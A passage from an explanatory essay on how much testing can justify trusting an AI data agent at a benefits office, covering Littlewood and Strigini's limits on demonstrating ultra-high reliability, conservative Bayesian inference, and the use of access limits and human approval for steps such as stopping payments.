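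This comparison takes much less work than a new audit because people examine only the differences. But the bounds add up with every update. If the supplier changed the model twice a year, the combined bound would soon be too loose to justify much authority, and the office would need new audits of live work. Task B needs 19 months to reach a 1% bound, so no single model would be in use long enough to reach it.

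### Failures too rare to test for

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with software for uses such as aircraft and railways. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and they argued that testing alone could not establish a rate that low.

Suppose software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier information about its reliability. On their model, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

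R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, R is one half, so a failure-free period gives only an even chance of another of the same length. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. For the benefits office, 300 clean analyses give roughly an even chance that the next 300 will also be clean.

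Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence. A developer's past successes help only if the new product is similar enough to the earlier ones. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real world. Independent versions of a program can back each other up, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as Bhardwaj and colleagues later found with AI agents. Combining these sources supports somewhat stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't think it would close the gap.

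Littlewood and Strigini's argument doesn't set a single limit for all software, and their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) rejects the common reading that it does. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can observe. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so it mattered more whether the method for judging each result was reliable. That is more doubtful for a data agent, because the judge is often a person who misses some errors.

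The office doesn't need aircraft-level reliability for most of its work. A few hundred audited queries can support a 1% limit for task A. But to be 95% confident that no more than one decision in 10,000 wrongly stops a payment, the office would need about 30,000 decisions without an error, which would take 62 years at 40 flags a month.

### Starting from a cautious belief

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but people can easily assume more than they know. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. A standard Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that this suits systems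 that have never failed in tests, because without failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

In the simplest case, the assessor states only how confident they are that the system can never fail in a particular way. Suppose they are 50% confident, and 300 trials show no such failure. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the chance that another 300 trials will also show none is 83%. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the chance is 48%.

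It would be hard to defend even 10% confidence that a language model will never misread a table, so the method is better suited to the ordinary programs around the agent. An engineer might have good reason to believe that a short program comparing row counts has no faults, and test results could then strengthen that belief.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method by calculating worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation for wider sets of starting beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests whose results may not be independent. It also describes earlier work on self-driving cars that identified circumstances in which road testing could never demonstrate the required level of safety. These methods make the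 assumptions visible and keep people from concluding too much from a record without failures, but they can't replace missing evidence.

### What evidence can justify in task D

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on almost perfect software. They cited guidance for the UK nuclear industry that never allowed a safety assessment to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore also needed separate safety mechanisms. The office can take the same approach to household flags by asking, for each step, whether it could collect enough evidence in a reasonable time.

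| Step in task D | What it should rest on |
|---|---|
| Drafting flags for an investigator | Replays of old cases and audits of current flags |
| Choosing which flags get a shorter review | A sequential test, with audits of the shorter reviews |
| Ruling out households so that nobody looks at them | A random sample of those households, if the office can justify investigating them |
| Sending an investigator without prior review | Human approval |
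| Stopping a payment | An access limit, human approval and any legal bar |

Evidence can justify the first two steps because an investigator still sees every flag, and the office can learn within months how often the agent is wrong. The office should count a flag as correct only after investigations and appeals have finished, which will slow the test down. Letting the agent rule households out is harder to justify because the office normally never finds out whether the agent was right.

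For stopping payments, an access limit gives protection that a good record can't. *Reason Less, Verify More* argues generally for a deterministic gate, a fixed rule in ordinary software that blocks a known forbidden step every time the rule applies. Running the agent again only changes the odds of that step. If the agent's login can't change a payment, the protection doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. In an EU country, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could also apply, however good the agent's record is.

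Limiting the agent's access can't prevent a mistaken home visit, because the agent only has to put a name on a list and someone else makes the visit. The investigator who reads the file beforehand has to catch the mistake.
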